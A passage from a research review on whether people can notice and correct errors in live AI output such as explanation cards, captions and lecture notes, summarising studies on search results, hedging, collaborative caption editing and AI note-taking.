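Even the fastest group needed about 25 seconds per judgement, much longer than the 7 seconds a card may stay on screen. But the source for a live card can be much shorter than three paragraphs. A tool could show the sentence in which the speaker used the term, and a listener could read it in a few seconds. She might then notice a transcription error, such as "remote sending", or doubt that "TSU" means a university. The sentence wouldn't help her catch the false definition of "pre-training", because the speaker used the term without defining it.

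### Search results beside a claim

Checking a definition usually requires an outside source, such as a web search. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 Americans rate the accuracy of nine AI answers to general questions. Three answers were correct, three slightly wrong and three very wrong. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results, and some had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot.

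| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Very wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more doubtful of wrong answers, whether they or the AI had searched. Only people who searched for themselves rated correct answers higher. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own answer. About 91% of the results contained a correct answer in both groups, so the results themselves don't explain the difference.

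The improvement was modest. With search results in front of them, people still rated slightly wrong answers at about 3.4, closer to "completely accurate" than "completely inaccurate". People who had searched were the most confident in their ratings of correct answers (4.32 out of 5, against 3.91 without results). For wrong answers, their confidence wasn't significantly higher than that of people without results.

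Searching during a talk isn't realistic for most listeners. If the tool supplies search results, listeners don't have to type, but they still have to read and compare the results. Supplied results worked about as well against wrong answers as searching did, and they would fit better in a glossary that listeners can open during a break. Participants who had search results also gave the AI a lower overall rating, so a company may not want to add them to its product.

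### Checking answers against a video

Someone who follows an event has seen or heard the source, which should help them catch some errors. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. In it, 917 people from the US and UK completed 8,253 tasks, each a question about a recorded news or history video. The videos lasted either under a minute or one to five minutes. Participants could watch as much as they liked, and two of the three groups could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos.

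The assistant was helpful for the first two of three rounds. In the third, it kept helping one group but gave the other plausible wrong answers, and participants weren't told of the change until afterwards.

When the assistant was helpful, it raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points when people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but by only 3 to 7 points when they had. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy among those who hadn't watched fell to about 20%, which was 29 to 32 points lower than among people who hadn't watched and had no AI. For those who had watched, the loss was only 5 to 9 points.

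Watching the relevant part of the video therefore seems to protect people well, though those who chose to watch may also have been more careful. But fewer people watched as they got used to the assistant. By the third round, people in the group with the misleading assistant had skipped the relevant part for 45% of answers about short videos, some of which lasted less than a minute, and 60% of answers about long ones.

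A minority of people did become suspicious of the misleading assistant. For short videos, people asked the AI and then checked the video for 7.9% of answers with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the misleading one. For long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. Unlike the helpful assistant, the misleading one didn't save people time on short videos, probably because some of them stopped to check.

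Users' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, good AI or misleading AI. People who hadn't watched the relevant part were slightly less confident than those who had. As with the film questions in Marcoccia and colleagues' study, users' confidence gave little indication that the AI had misled them.

An attentive listener is like the people who watched. If AI notes misreport a figure she just heard, she has a fair chance of noticing while she remembers it. A colleague who skips the meeting and reads the notes can't catch errors this way, and neither can a deaf viewer who relies entirely on captions to follow the speech. Following the talk also doesn't help the listener catch errors in information the speaker never gave, such as most definitions. And she has to notice any error from memory while listening to the next sentence.

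### Hedged wording, shorter answers and highlighting

A tool can also warn users that its output may be wrong by hedging, for example with "this probably means". One of Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' participants asked for wording such as "I can't be too sure", and one of Chang and colleagues' would have preferred no information to misleading information. Some of the blind people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed thought confidence ratings would let them dismiss doubtful results quickly, while others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing.

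Hedging can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but the wording has to vary with the tool's actual uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' study, a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Constant hedging can encourage learners to be careful, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. It may also have put them off some right answers, which would help explain why they didn't consistently learn more.

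Other research is more encouraging about showing users an AI's uncertainty. Irons and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's first-person hedging lowered users' trust in it and made them more accurate. Kim and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, including some on hedged wording and highlighted passages, and found that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on AI appropriately. Neither paper gives separate results for right and wrong output, so it is unclear how many correct answers users rejected.

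A hedge of two or three words fits on a live card, but if it appears on every card, listeners will probably learn to ignore it, as they ignore a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

Shorter answers make logical errors easier to detect, as Li and colleagues found, but they may also make people reject correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, leaving out Theta's explanations made its answers much shorter and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points and of right answers by 11. Designers of live cards have little choice about length, because the cards have to be short.

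Highlighting doubtful words or cards is probably the best fit for live use, because a listener can notice a colour without reading anything extra. It could also help her decide what to look up after the meeting. But its usefulness depends on how accurately the software chooses what to highlight. Three of the product manager's 60 cards are false. A detector that did as well on those cards as GPT-4o mini did on hallucinated transcripts in Jasiński and colleagues' test would highlight about six cards, of which two would be false and four correct.

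Six cards are few enough to check after a meeting, but one false card would still look safe. The missing highlight might even make it more convincing, just as people may assume an unlabelled headline is true. A detector of this quality would probably also raise more false alarms on real cards, because precision falls when errors are rare. Newer models should do better, but researchers still need to test whether people following live speech notice the highlights and doubt the right cards.

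## Can people correct live output quickly enough to be useful?

Live captions are a good test of whether people can correct AI output during an event, because a hearing person can compare the text with the speech. The product manager needs outside knowledge to see that her card on "pre-training" is false, but anyone who hears the speaker say "remote sensing" can tell that the caption "remote sending" is wrong. Keeping up is difficult, though, because people speak up to ten times faster than they type, and an editor who stops to fix one word may miss the next mistake.

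Wald (2006), in *Creating accessible educational multimedia through editing automatic speech recognition captioning*, described editing lecture captions in real time for students who can't easily follow speech by ear. Speech recognisers then made so many mistakes that an editor could hardly keep up, but they now make few enough for the approach to be practical, at least with a clear speaker.

### Three editors and a ten-minute video

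In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann tested live correction with 60 hearing people, mostly computer science students, in 20 groups of three. Each group watched a German science video that played without stopping while an automatic transcript appeared word by word in a shared document. All three members could change any word and see each person's changes in a different colour, but they couldn't talk to each other. The researchers asked them to fix wrong words and ignore punctuation and capital letters.

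The 1,381-word transcript started with a word error rate of 9.3%, which is about 128 errors, or one every five seconds. Editing reduced the rate to an average of 6.2%, and every group improved the text, with final rates from 5.2% to 7.4%. On average, a group of three removed about 43 errors in ten minutes, or between one and two per person per minute. Punctuation errors also fell by 23%, although nobody had asked the editors to fix them.

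Kuhn and colleagues tried four ways of dividing the work, with five groups for each:

| How the editors divided the work | Word error rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone edited everything at once | 6.2% |
| Each heard the sound with a different delay (0, 10 or 20 seconds) | 6.5% |
| They took turns with sections of the text | 6.3% |
| Two took turns and the third proofread 10 seconds behind | 5.8% |

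The differences could easily be due to chance. The arrangement mattered more to the editors. Most of those who edited everything at once reported conflicts with their teammates' changes, while those who took turns had fewer conflicts and more time to review their part.

The conditions were favourable, with one professional speaker, clear pronunciation and a high-quality recording. In a meeting where people interrupt each other, the recogniser would make more errors and the editors would find it harder to hear the right words. The researchers measured errors in the finished transcript, so the results don't show how soon each correction appeared. Someone reading live would have seen many of the wrong words before they were corrected.

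### What editing costs the editor

The editors improved the transcript but understood less of the video than people who only watched it. In a quiz afterwards, they answered an average of 4.0 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for the 15 watchers. They also rated their mental load at 44.4 out of 100, compared with the watchers' 13.4. Kuhn and colleagues don't consider 44 an excessive load, but 33 of the 60 editors reported that they couldn't follow the content at all. Many explained that they had been listening for errors rather than meaning.

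Some of the gap may come from reading the captions rather than editing them, because the comparison group had no captions. A group that read the captions without correcting them would have separated the effects of reading and editing. Still, 25 editors said they lost track of what was being said because they were correcting a caption or had just corrected one.

This is why Kuhn and colleagues want dedicated editors who don't need to learn from the event. A university could hire three students from another course to caption a lecture, but a small meeting has few people to spare. Three editors would have been nearly a third of the ten-person team that tried ParseJargon.

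Correcting captions doesn't always interfere with learning. *Exploring collaborative caption editing to augment video-based learning* (Bhavya, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 study by Culbertson and colleagues in which learners corrected captions in foreign-language videos without learning less. In Bhavya and colleagues' own study, 58 students corrected the captions of 89 recorded lectures at the end of a course. They had two weeks for each of two rounds of corrections and made about 117 word-level edits per twelve-minute video. Students can pause a recording while they make a correction. The harm to understanding therefore probably comes from correcting under time pressure.

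### How long readers will wait

A live captioning service can hold each caption back until someone has checked it, or show it immediately and correct it later. With movingimage's *AI Subtitle Editor*, a commercial tool for live streams, an operator can edit subtitles until the system sends them out. Viewers see the corrected version, but giving the operator more time to check lengthens the delay. If the service shows captions immediately, viewers see the mistakes, and words that change on screen can distract them.

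Caption readers generally dislike delay. Kuhn and colleagues also ran focus groups with 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who rated the importance of low delay at 5.4 out of 7 on average, with at least half rating it 7. Many combine captions with lip-reading or with what they can hear, and late text no longer matches the speaker's lips or voice.

In Thompson and colleagues' survey of caption users, a two-second delay lowered quality ratings for automatic captions from 5.20 to 4.81 out of 7. Ratings for broadcast captions fell from 5.09 to 3.66 with their original delay, which averaged about 8.5 seconds. One participant preferred incomplete captions in time with the speech to better ones that lagged behind. Another found captions with mistakes easier to follow than late ones, unless a large chunk was missing.

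When neither kind of caption was late, the automatic ones scored only about 0.1 points higher, despite their much lower word error rate. A two-second delay lowered scores by nearly four times that amount. The two kinds of caption also differed in other ways, such as punctuation, so this isn't a clean comparison of accuracy with speed. But it suggests that holding captions back for several seconds to remove a third of the errors could easily leave viewers less satisfied.

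Deaf viewers minded delay less than hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers. They were also less likely to have the sound on, so they less often had speech to compare the captions with. Someone who depends entirely on captions can't hear that a word is wrong, so a correction may be worth waiting a second or two for.

In a conversation, delay also affects who gets to speak. McDonnell, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Social, Environmental, and Technical*, interviewed 15 deaf and hard-of-hearing people about captions in small groups. One said his captions lagged by about eight seconds. They still showed a colleague talking after the colleague had finished, so he couldn't tell when to join in and sometimes found he had interrupted someone else. Holding captions back for editing would make this worse.

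### Corrections that also train the recogniser

Live correction would be more worthwhile if each correction prevented later errors. In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2026) designed a system to do this for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, whom speech recognisers often transcribe badly. Unlike in Kuhn and colleagues' study, the deaf or hard-of-hearing person speaks and a hearing partner corrects the captions.

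The partner can replace a wrong word or mark it as doubtful, and the speaker can accept, change or reject the correction. A language model then writes a short sentence containing the corrected word for the speaker to record. If the recogniser wrote "fok" for "fork", the sentence might be "She picked up the fork from the table." The system trains that speaker's own copy of the recogniser on the new recordings, which took less than a minute in the study. The recogniser therefore improves between conversations or during breaks, not while someone is talking.

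Wu and Jain tested this with 12 speakers and six hearing partners over video calls. Each speaker read five scripts of about 600 words, with correction, recording and training after each of the first four. On average, each speaker recorded about five minutes of extra speech. The median word error rate for their speech fell from 49.5% on the first script to 34.5% on the last, and the rate fell for all 12 speakers.

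The captions were still poor, with roughly one error for every three words. Wu and Jain used a small version of Whisper so they could retrain it quickly. A larger recogniser would probably make fewer errors to begin with, leaving less room for improvement. The speakers were also reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation.

The final recognisers made fewer errors than both the original version and one trained on about five minutes of other people's atypical speech. But Wu and Jain did not test one trained on five minutes of arbitrary sentences from the same speaker, so the experiment shows that personal recordings help, but it can't show that the partner's corrections made those recordings more useful.

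The corrections achieved little as live editing. Partners corrected or flagged an average of 72 words or phrases per session, while the captions for the first four scripts probably contained around a thousand errors. Nobody can keep up with that many errors, and the partners didn't try. One marked doubtful words first and went back to fix them, and another corrected only errors that kept recurring. These strategies make sense for training a recogniser, but they leave most errors in the current conversation uncorrected.

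The partners described the effort as manageable, but Wu and Jain did not measure their workload or test how much they understood, and recommend that future studies do both. Kuhn and colleagues' quiz results are a good reason to do so, because a conversation partner has to reply to the speaker as well as correct the output.

### Asking a colleague to help

Colleagues have an advantage over hired editors because they know the subject. Someone on the team can tell at once that "TSU" means the Technology Strategy Unit. Many of the people McDonnell et al. interviewed had colleagues who already typed corrections for misheard jargon into the meeting chat. The caption stays wrong, so the reader has to work out which word the message refers to, but the correction takes a few seconds and nobody has to edit continuously.

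Of the 13 people who discussed a tool for correcting captions as a group, 10 were interested. The other three doubted that a group could make corrections quickly enough. One of the 13 questioned whether anyone could take part in a conversation and correct its captions at the same time, and wanted a person dedicated to correcting them. Kuhn and colleagues later recommended the same thing.

Asking for this help can also be awkward. One interviewee called the work of making conversations suitable for captions a "constant scourge" that usually fell to her. Another was talking to her notetaker during a meeting when somebody stood up and asked why they were talking in the corner. She had to explain in front of everyone that she couldn't hear, and after that preferred to manage on her own. A correction tool that relies on colleagues' goodwill could put people in the same position every week.

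The speakers who tried EvolveCaptions had similar worries. One didn't want to burden colleagues or friends, and another would ask only someone who had known them for five or ten years. Some feared that a partner might change their meaning while tidying up the words. Speakers can reject a correction, which protects against this but gives them another thing to check while talking. Four of the six hearing partners preferred to correct captions for people they knew well, and the other two would help anyone who asked.

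Both sides were more willing to make the effort in work meetings than in casual conversation. This makes sense because errors matter more at work, and colleagues meet often enough to benefit from a recogniser that has learned their voices.

### Do readers understand corrected text better?

Kuhn and colleagues' focus groups watched the same video in four parts, with captions that had word error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. They rated the 5% captions significantly easier to understand than the 10% captions. The edited transcripts' error rate, 6.2%, falls between those two. *Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition for Accessible Real-Time Captioning* (2025), a doctoral thesis on this method, concludes that correction can raise readers' acceptance of automatic captions from medium to high.

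That conclusion is plausible but indirect, because the focus groups never saw the edited captions. Each error rate was also used in a different part of the video, so some parts may have been easier to follow regardless of the errors. The readers also rated their own understanding instead of taking a test.

The closest test of comprehension used recorded lectures. Munteanu, Baecker and Penn (2006) had 48 people answer questions using a perfect transcript, one with 25% word errors, one with 45%, or no transcript. Performance improved steadily as the transcripts became more accurate. The researchers judged that transcripts with 25% errors or fewer would be useful, but that 45% was too many. If the relationship is just as steady at low error rates, a fall from 9.3% to 6.2% would improve comprehension only slightly, unless the editors fixed the words that mattered most.

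Editors seem to favour important words when they make corrections, but the evidence is modest. In Kolkhorst, Kilgour and colleagues' *Evaluation of Interactive User Corrections for Lecture Transcription*, 11 people without transcription experience corrected extracts from German lectures after the lectures had ended. They reduced the word error rate from 32.7% to 22.1%, a relative fall of 32.5%. For less common words, which tend to carry the content, the fall was 34.7%. Editors repeatedly fixed terms central to a lecture, but they often didn't restore missing adjectives and adverbs.

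A 2008 study by Munteanu and colleagues achieved a larger reduction with a transcript that students could edit like a wiki. According to Kolkhorst and colleagues, its editors removed 53% of the errors, starting from an error rate of 50% to 60%. That would leave a rate of roughly 24% to 28%, close to the later study's result even though the transcript started out much worse. Kolkhorst and colleagues suggest that people stop correcting once a transcript is good enough to use. If so, editors may leave many errors in a fairly accurate transcript even when they have plenty of time.

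### When editing adds errors

Editors also make mistakes of their own. Only 77% of the edits in Kolkhorst and colleagues' study were right. Many of the others were harmless to a reader, such as "aligment" for "alignment", but an editor can also replace a correct word with a wrong one. Whether editing helps therefore depends on how many errors people repair and how many they introduce:

Error share after editing = e(1 − d r) + (1 − e) f

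Here e is the share of items that were wrong before editing, d is the share of those errors that the editor notices, r is the share of noticed errors that the editor repairs correctly, and f is the share of correct items that the editor makes wrong. The first part of the formula gives the errors that remain, and the second part gives the errors that the editor adds.

Suppose that 10% of items are wrong, the editor repairs 80% of the errors she notices, and she spoils 1% of the correct items. These are invented values, though 80% is close to the share of right edits in the lecture study. If she notices 15% of the errors, which is about how often the statistics learners reported their chatbot's mistakes, the calculation is:

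0.10 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.8) + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.088 + 0.009 = 0.097

All her work reduces the error share only from 10% to 9.7%. If she notices 60%, it falls to 6.1%:

0.10 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.8) + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.052 + 0.009 = 0.061

The second result is similar to what Kuhn and colleagues' groups achieved. Since they removed a third of the errors overall, they must have noticed and correctly repaired at least a third of them, and more if they spoiled any correct words. (The match is approximate, because word error rate also counts missing and added words.)

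Editing reduces errors only if the editor corrects more items than she introduces errors into, and this becomes harder as the AI improves. If only 2% of items are wrong before editing, the editor who notices 60% of errors leaves 2.02% wrong, so her work makes almost no difference. When a recogniser is very accurate, letting people correct only the words they are sure about may work better than asking them to check everything.

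Explanation cards are harder to correct than captions because the listener can't hear the correct explanation. Three of the product manager's 60 cards are false. If she notices 15% of the errors and the other values stay the same, she fixes an average of 0.36 cards and introduces errors into 0.57 correct ones, leaving slightly more false cards than before. A colleague who knows the field would notice more of the errors, but he doesn't need the cards and probably isn't reading them.

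## Does editing AI notes improve understanding of the material?

In Kuhn and colleagues' study, people who edited a video's captions understood less of it than people who only watched. Their job was to match single words to the speaker's. But someone editing notes, for example by cutting an AI summary down to one line, has to decide what matters and how to phrase it, and that effort may help her learn.

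Nobody seems to have directly tested whether editing AI notes improves understanding. In the closest live experiment, students understood lectures better with short AI summaries, which they often edited, than with finished AI notes, which they rarely edited. But the two kinds of notes differed in other ways, so the editing may not have been the reason.

### Producing words and reading them

People remember a word better if they have produced it themselves. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) gave this finding its name. In the paper's first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 cards. Half the students read pairs such as "rapid–fast" aloud. The other half saw "rapid–f", knew that the answer was a synonym, and had to produce "fast" themselves. Both groups said the same words, so the result can't be due to people choosing words they find memorable. When each word was later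 shown beside two new ones, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices.

Four more experiments found the same advantage, including when students didn't expect a test and when they had to recall the words without any cue.

The benefit may be narrow, though. In one recognition test, students remembered words they had produced better than words they had read, but they were no better at remembering the word printed beside each one. When they had to recall the words instead, they remembered 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read. They recalled 53% of the words printed beside the ones they had produced and 51% of those printed beside the ones they had read. If editing works the same way, a user who changes one word in an AI summary may remember that word better but the rest of the sentence no better. Rewriting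 the whole sentence should help more.

These experiments tested memory for single words, and a listener can remember the word "pre-training" without knowing what it means. In the first two experiments, Slamecka and Graf excluded items for which students produced a wrong word, so the results don't show how well people remember their own mistakes. If the effect extends to false statements, putting an AI's error into one's own words could make the error harder to forget.

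### Notes as learning and notes as a record

Taking notes may make people think harder about what they hear, which researchers call the encoding function. The notes can also help later by giving people something to reread, which is the external storage function. *The Value of Taking Notes During Lectures* (Anderson and Armbruster, 1986) traces the distinction to an educator named Seward, who wrote in 1910 that students take notes to have a record for exams, but that the main purpose should be to keep them "alert, clearheaded, and responsible" during the lecture.

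*Instructional Strategies* (Di Vesta, 1971) summarises early experiments on the two functions of note-taking. Di Vesta and Gray compared students who took notes with students who only listened, and separately varied whether students could rehearse the material afterwards. Taking notes improved recall, which Di Vesta considered evidence that note-taking does more than store information.

In a study by Di Vesta's colleague Weener, students who expected an immediate test took half as many notes as those who expected a delayed one, but did better on an essay test whether it came early or late. Di Vesta suggests that the students who expected a delay were using their notes for storage and thinking less about the material as they listened. AI notes could have a similar effect, because they give listeners a full record without any writing.

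Editing might restore some of the encoding, depending on what the user does. Anderson and Armbruster rank types of notes by how much thought they require, from copying the speaker word for word (the least), to picking out the main points, to paraphrasing or drawing inferences (the most). Edits vary in the same way. Fixing a typo in an AI note takes almost no thought about the subject, while merging two notes into a conclusion takes a lot.

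The evidence that taking notes during a lecture helps people learn is mixed. Anderson and Armbruster counted 10 experiments that found a benefit and 14 that didn't. Of the nine that used live lectures, only three found a benefit. Speed seems to be part of the reason. Di Vesta and Gray's recordings lasted five minutes and ran at 100 words a minute. In a 1972 study by Peters, the speaker talked at 146 or 202 words a minute, and students who took notes scored lower than those who only listened. The video in Kuhn and colleagues' caption study ran at about 138 words a minute, so the older findings suggest that any writing would have been difficult at that speed.

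Aiken, Thomas and Shennum found that students who took notes in pauses between parts of a talk recalled more than students who took notes while the speaker was talking. A listener with AI notes could similarly wait to edit them until the speaker stops for questions.

In another study that Anderson and Armbruster review, Howe found that students recalled 34% of the items they had written down but only 5% of those they hadn't. Writing may have helped, but students probably also wrote down what they found clearest or most interesting, and they might have remembered those items anyway. The benefit of editing is hard to measure for the same reason, since people may edit the parts of the notes they would have remembered without editing them.

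### Three versions of live lecture notes

*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* reports the experiment that comes closest to testing live editing. Thirty students at the University of Michigan, all of whom had said they found note-taking difficult, watched three recorded lectures about language models on a large screen. Each lecture lasted about nine minutes, and students couldn't replay any of it. They took notes on their own computers with a different version of the tool for each lecture:

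- **Transcript:** the speaker's words, divided into blocks of a sentence or a few short sentences.
- **Short summaries:** an AI summary of each block, about every 15 seconds.
- **Automatic notes:** structured AI notes, each covering one to two minutes of the lecture.

Every version had the same text editor, where students could type, drag in the AI's text and edit it. Students used the versions in different orders.

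After each lecture, students had one minute to tidy their notes. They then answered two multiple-choice and three open questions without the notes, which tested what they had learned while listening. Afterwards, they could revise their answers using the notes, which also tested how useful the notes were as a record.

| Average per student | Transcript | Short summaries | Automatic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
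| Test score without notes | 11.85 | 13.88 | 10.28 |
| Score after revising with notes | 13.29 | 15.29 | 12.12 |
| AI units added to the notes | 1.14 | 8.03 | 10.03 |
| Share of those units changed | 26.3% | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Words typed by hand | 110 | 87 | 94 |
| Total words in the notes | 144 | 170 | 301 |
| Effort of reading the AI's text (1–7) | 4.57 | 3.07 | 2.93 |
| "Reading the AI-generated notes enhanced my understanding" (1–7) | 4.23 | 4.83 | 5.23 |

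(The transcript scores follow from the published differences between versions. A unit is one block of transcript, one summary, or one point within the automatic notes.)

Students scored 3.6 points higher with short summaries than with automatic notes. This is a very large difference, more than one standard deviation, and is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). They also scored two points higher with summaries than with the transcript, but this result is less certain (p = 0.034). The evidence that the transcript was better than the automatic notes is weaker still, because the gap of about 1.6 points just reached significance in one analysis (p = 0.044).

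Students scored lowest after revising their answers with the automatic notes, even though these gave them the most text to consult. The researchers suggest that notes are harder to interpret when an AI has organised them. But revising raised scores by 1.8 points with the automatic notes and by 1.4 with each of the other versions, so the automatic notes seem to have been about as useful to consult as the others, though lower scorers also had more room to improve. The main difference in scores arose earlier, while students were listening.

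Students nevertheless preferred the automatic notes, mainly because they took less effort, although the transcript was the only alternative they rated significantly less usable. They also rated the automatic notes highest for improving their understanding. One student admitted to "zoning out" while using them.

### What else could explain the scores

The experiment compared three kinds of AI text, but students could edit all three, so it can't show what editing contributed.

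The versions also differed in length and timing. The summaries appeared every 15 seconds, while students still remembered the sentence each one covered. The automatic notes arrived a minute or two later, after the speaker had moved on, and one student complained that everything came in "a giant chunk". The transcript was prompt, but students found it much harder to read. Only the summaries were both prompt and easy to read, which could explain their higher scores even if editing had no effect.

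The amount students wrote doesn't match the scores either. They typed the fewest words with the summaries and the most with the transcript, though chance could explain those differences. With the transcript, 19 of the 30 used none of the AI's text. If writing one's own notes mattered most, students should have scored best with the transcript. Ten students also ignored the automatic notes and wrote their own. If those ten scored as badly as the others, accepting the AI's text too passively can't explain the whole result.

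Students chose how much to edit, so understanding the material may have led them to edit more, rather than the reverse. A student who follows the lecture easily has more attention to spare and a better idea of what to change. The automatic notes were also more polished, which left less to improve. The researchers counted edits by comparing the AI's original text with the finished notes, so they missed some of what students did along the way, such as reorganising or deleting text.

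The study also had no group without AI. The researchers left one out because students could ignore the AI's text or minimise the panel showing it. But a student who knows that the AI is keeping a record may listen differently even if she never looks at it. The results therefore can't show whether the summaries were better than ordinary note-taking or the automatic notes were worse.

Finally, the researchers prepared the summaries and automatic notes in advance and checked them against the lectures. Students shortened, reworded and rearranged accurate text, so the experiment did not test whether editing helps people catch errors. Suppose the product manager shortens the false note "pre-training means cleaning the data before a model learns from it" to "pre-training = cleaning data". She has selected and rephrased information, as the students did, but her note is still false.

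The experiment does give designers a good reason to try short, prompt summaries before they build a tool that delivers finished notes.

### Building a map or editing a finished one

In *MeetMap*, Chen, Yap and colleagues (2025) compared building a diagram from AI-written pieces with editing one the AI had already put together. (Three of them also worked on the lecture experiment.) Their tool, also called MeetMap, turns a video call into a diagram of the discussion. A language model summarises what each person says and labels it as a question, an idea, a "pro" or a "con". In one version, Human-Map, users drag these pieces onto a shared canvas and link them. In the other, AI-Map, the AI links the pieces into a small map for each topic, which users can edit.

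Ten pairs of students used both versions to discuss campus issues, such as whether lecturers should check attendance. For comparison, they also held an ordinary Zoom call with AI summaries and a shared document. Each discussion had two seven-minute parts, each followed by a three-minute break to review the notes.

Users found it difficult to edit the AI's map during the conversation. They tended to read the map while they talked and leave changes until afterwards, partly because they couldn't predict which pieces the AI would add next. They added, moved and linked pieces much more often with Human-Map.

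Fourteen of the 20 participants said that building the map themselves helped them understand the session better and recall it more easily, which fits the idea that organising information helps people learn it. Five said the discussion was harder to recall with AI-Map, including one who felt that the AI "adds another logic to explain the conversation".

But Chen and colleagues did not test comprehension or memory. In the lecture experiment, students thought the automatic notes helped their understanding most but scored lowest with them, so self-reports are a poor substitute for a test. People who have worked hard on a map may also want to believe the work was worthwhile. Users could edit both maps, so the map study can't show whether editing a finished map is better than just reading it.

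### A wrong label that started a discussion

In one MeetMap session, a participant noticed a point labelled "con" that they considered a "pro". They wondered aloud whether they and their partner had misunderstood each other and suggested discussing it further. Some participants said questioning an AI's label felt less confrontational than correcting their partner directly.

Here a misclassification may have improved understanding by exposing a disagreement that the pair might otherwise have missed. They could resolve it immediately because the person who had made the point was on the call.

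This single example shows only what can happen when someone notices the error. Seven participants said the labels helped them reflect or consider other views. One said that if an idea had three pros and one con, they would ask whether there were more cons. If that one con were a mislabelled pro, the pair would wrongly think they had considered an objection.

Building the map also seems to have made people less tolerant of the AI's mistakes. Six of the 20 said it made them more critical because they felt responsible for the result. One said that with Human-Map, they had to work out what a wrong piece was supposed to mean and then fix or replace it. With AI-Map, only two people pointed out inaccurate pieces, and another said they didn't mind some errors because the map took so little work.

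This could be a useful side effect of giving users more to do. But Chen and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the AI's pieces, so nobody knows what share of errors users caught with either version. AI-Map's users also opened the original transcript behind a piece more often, which suggests they were checking some of the output. They may have noticed errors and decided not to fix them.

### More effort without higher scores

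The best evidence against a large benefit from editing comes from reading, where Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, controlled how much of each note people wrote. In one experiment, 32 people each read six texts of about 500 words and made three notes in the margin of each. They used a different method for each text:

1. The AI wrote a summary.
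2. The AI wrote a summary with one or two gaps, and the reader chose the missing words from a menu.
3. The reader wrote a prompt, and the AI answered it.
4. The AI asked a question, and the reader answered it.
5. The reader wrote a note, and the AI suggested improvements.
6. The reader wrote a note without AI.

Two hours later, participants answered six questions on each text without looking at it. The median score was 4 out of 6 for texts with AI summaries and 5 out of 6 for each of the other methods. The differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Writing notes without AI brought at most a small gain over receiving a summary and took much more effort, with participants rating its mental demand at 61 out of 100, compared with 11.5 for the summary.

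The experiment had only 32 people, so it could have missed a real benefit, and scores did tend to be higher with the methods that required some work. But Joshi and Vogel ran follow-up experiments, including some with a 24-hour gap before the test and one with harder texts and a 12-point test. None showed a significant difference in comprehension.

They also tested whether people understand a text better when they choose which parts the AI should summarise. Thirty people either chose the parts themselves or let the AI choose. Choosing took about 40 seconds longer and made people feel much more strongly that the notes were their own, but it had no measurable effect on comprehension.

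The difference between reading and listening may explain why these results differ so much from those of the lectures. Joshi and Vogel's participants had the text in front of them and no time limit, so someone who received a ready-made summary could still read the original carefully. Staying engaged may matter more in a live talk, where a listener who stops paying attention because the AI is taking notes can't go back.

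Joshi and Vogel also cite a study by Kreijkes and colleagues in which high school students studied for a test held three days later. Those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who only asked a chatbot questions. This supports taking notes, but the students were not editing notes that an AI had written.

None of Joshi and Vogel's six methods involved rewriting an AI draft either. Readers who received a summary could only delete it or ask for another. The method with gaps is perhaps the closest to editing, since the reader completes a note that the AI has mostly written. It was the most popular of the six, and writing without AI was the least popular. A live tool could leave a gap in a summary for the user to fill, but nobody has tested whether listeners would have time to fill it.

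### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of editing, researchers would have to give everyone the same talk and the same AI notes at the same moments, then randomly decide who edits. Four groups would be enough:

- **Readers** see the notes but can't change them.
- **Optional editors** can change the notes if they want to.
- **Rewriters** have to put each note into their own words.
- **Recipients** see the notes that an earlier rewriter produced, but can't change them.

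If the recipients of the rewritten notes score as well as the rewriters, any benefit came from having better notes. If the rewriters score higher, the work of rewriting probably helped them learn.

The participants who can choose whether to edit are closest to users of a real tool, many of whom may leave an AI draft as it is. Researchers should include everyone in that group when they compare scores, even those who never edit, because people who choose to edit might have understood the talk better anyway.

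Rewriting could help people remember false notes as well as accurate ones, so some of the AI notes should contain planted errors, and the test should have separate questions on what the notes got right, what they got wrong and what they left out. Participants should take the test without their notes first and then with them, as in the lecture experiment, and again about a week later.

The experiment would need many more than 30 people. A standard formula gives the approximate number for each group when researchers compare two groups:

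n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The gap between short summaries and automatic notes was about 1.15 standard deviations, and 12 people per group would be enough to detect an effect that large. But that gap includes any effects of length and timing. If editing alone has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, each group needs about 174 people, or roughly 700 in total. Møller and colleagues' online video study was larger than that, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

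## Does the ability to edit make people rely on the AI too much?

People are more willing to use an AI when they can change its output. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. Later, in 2018, they reported that more people used an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, and that these users' forecasts also became more accurate.

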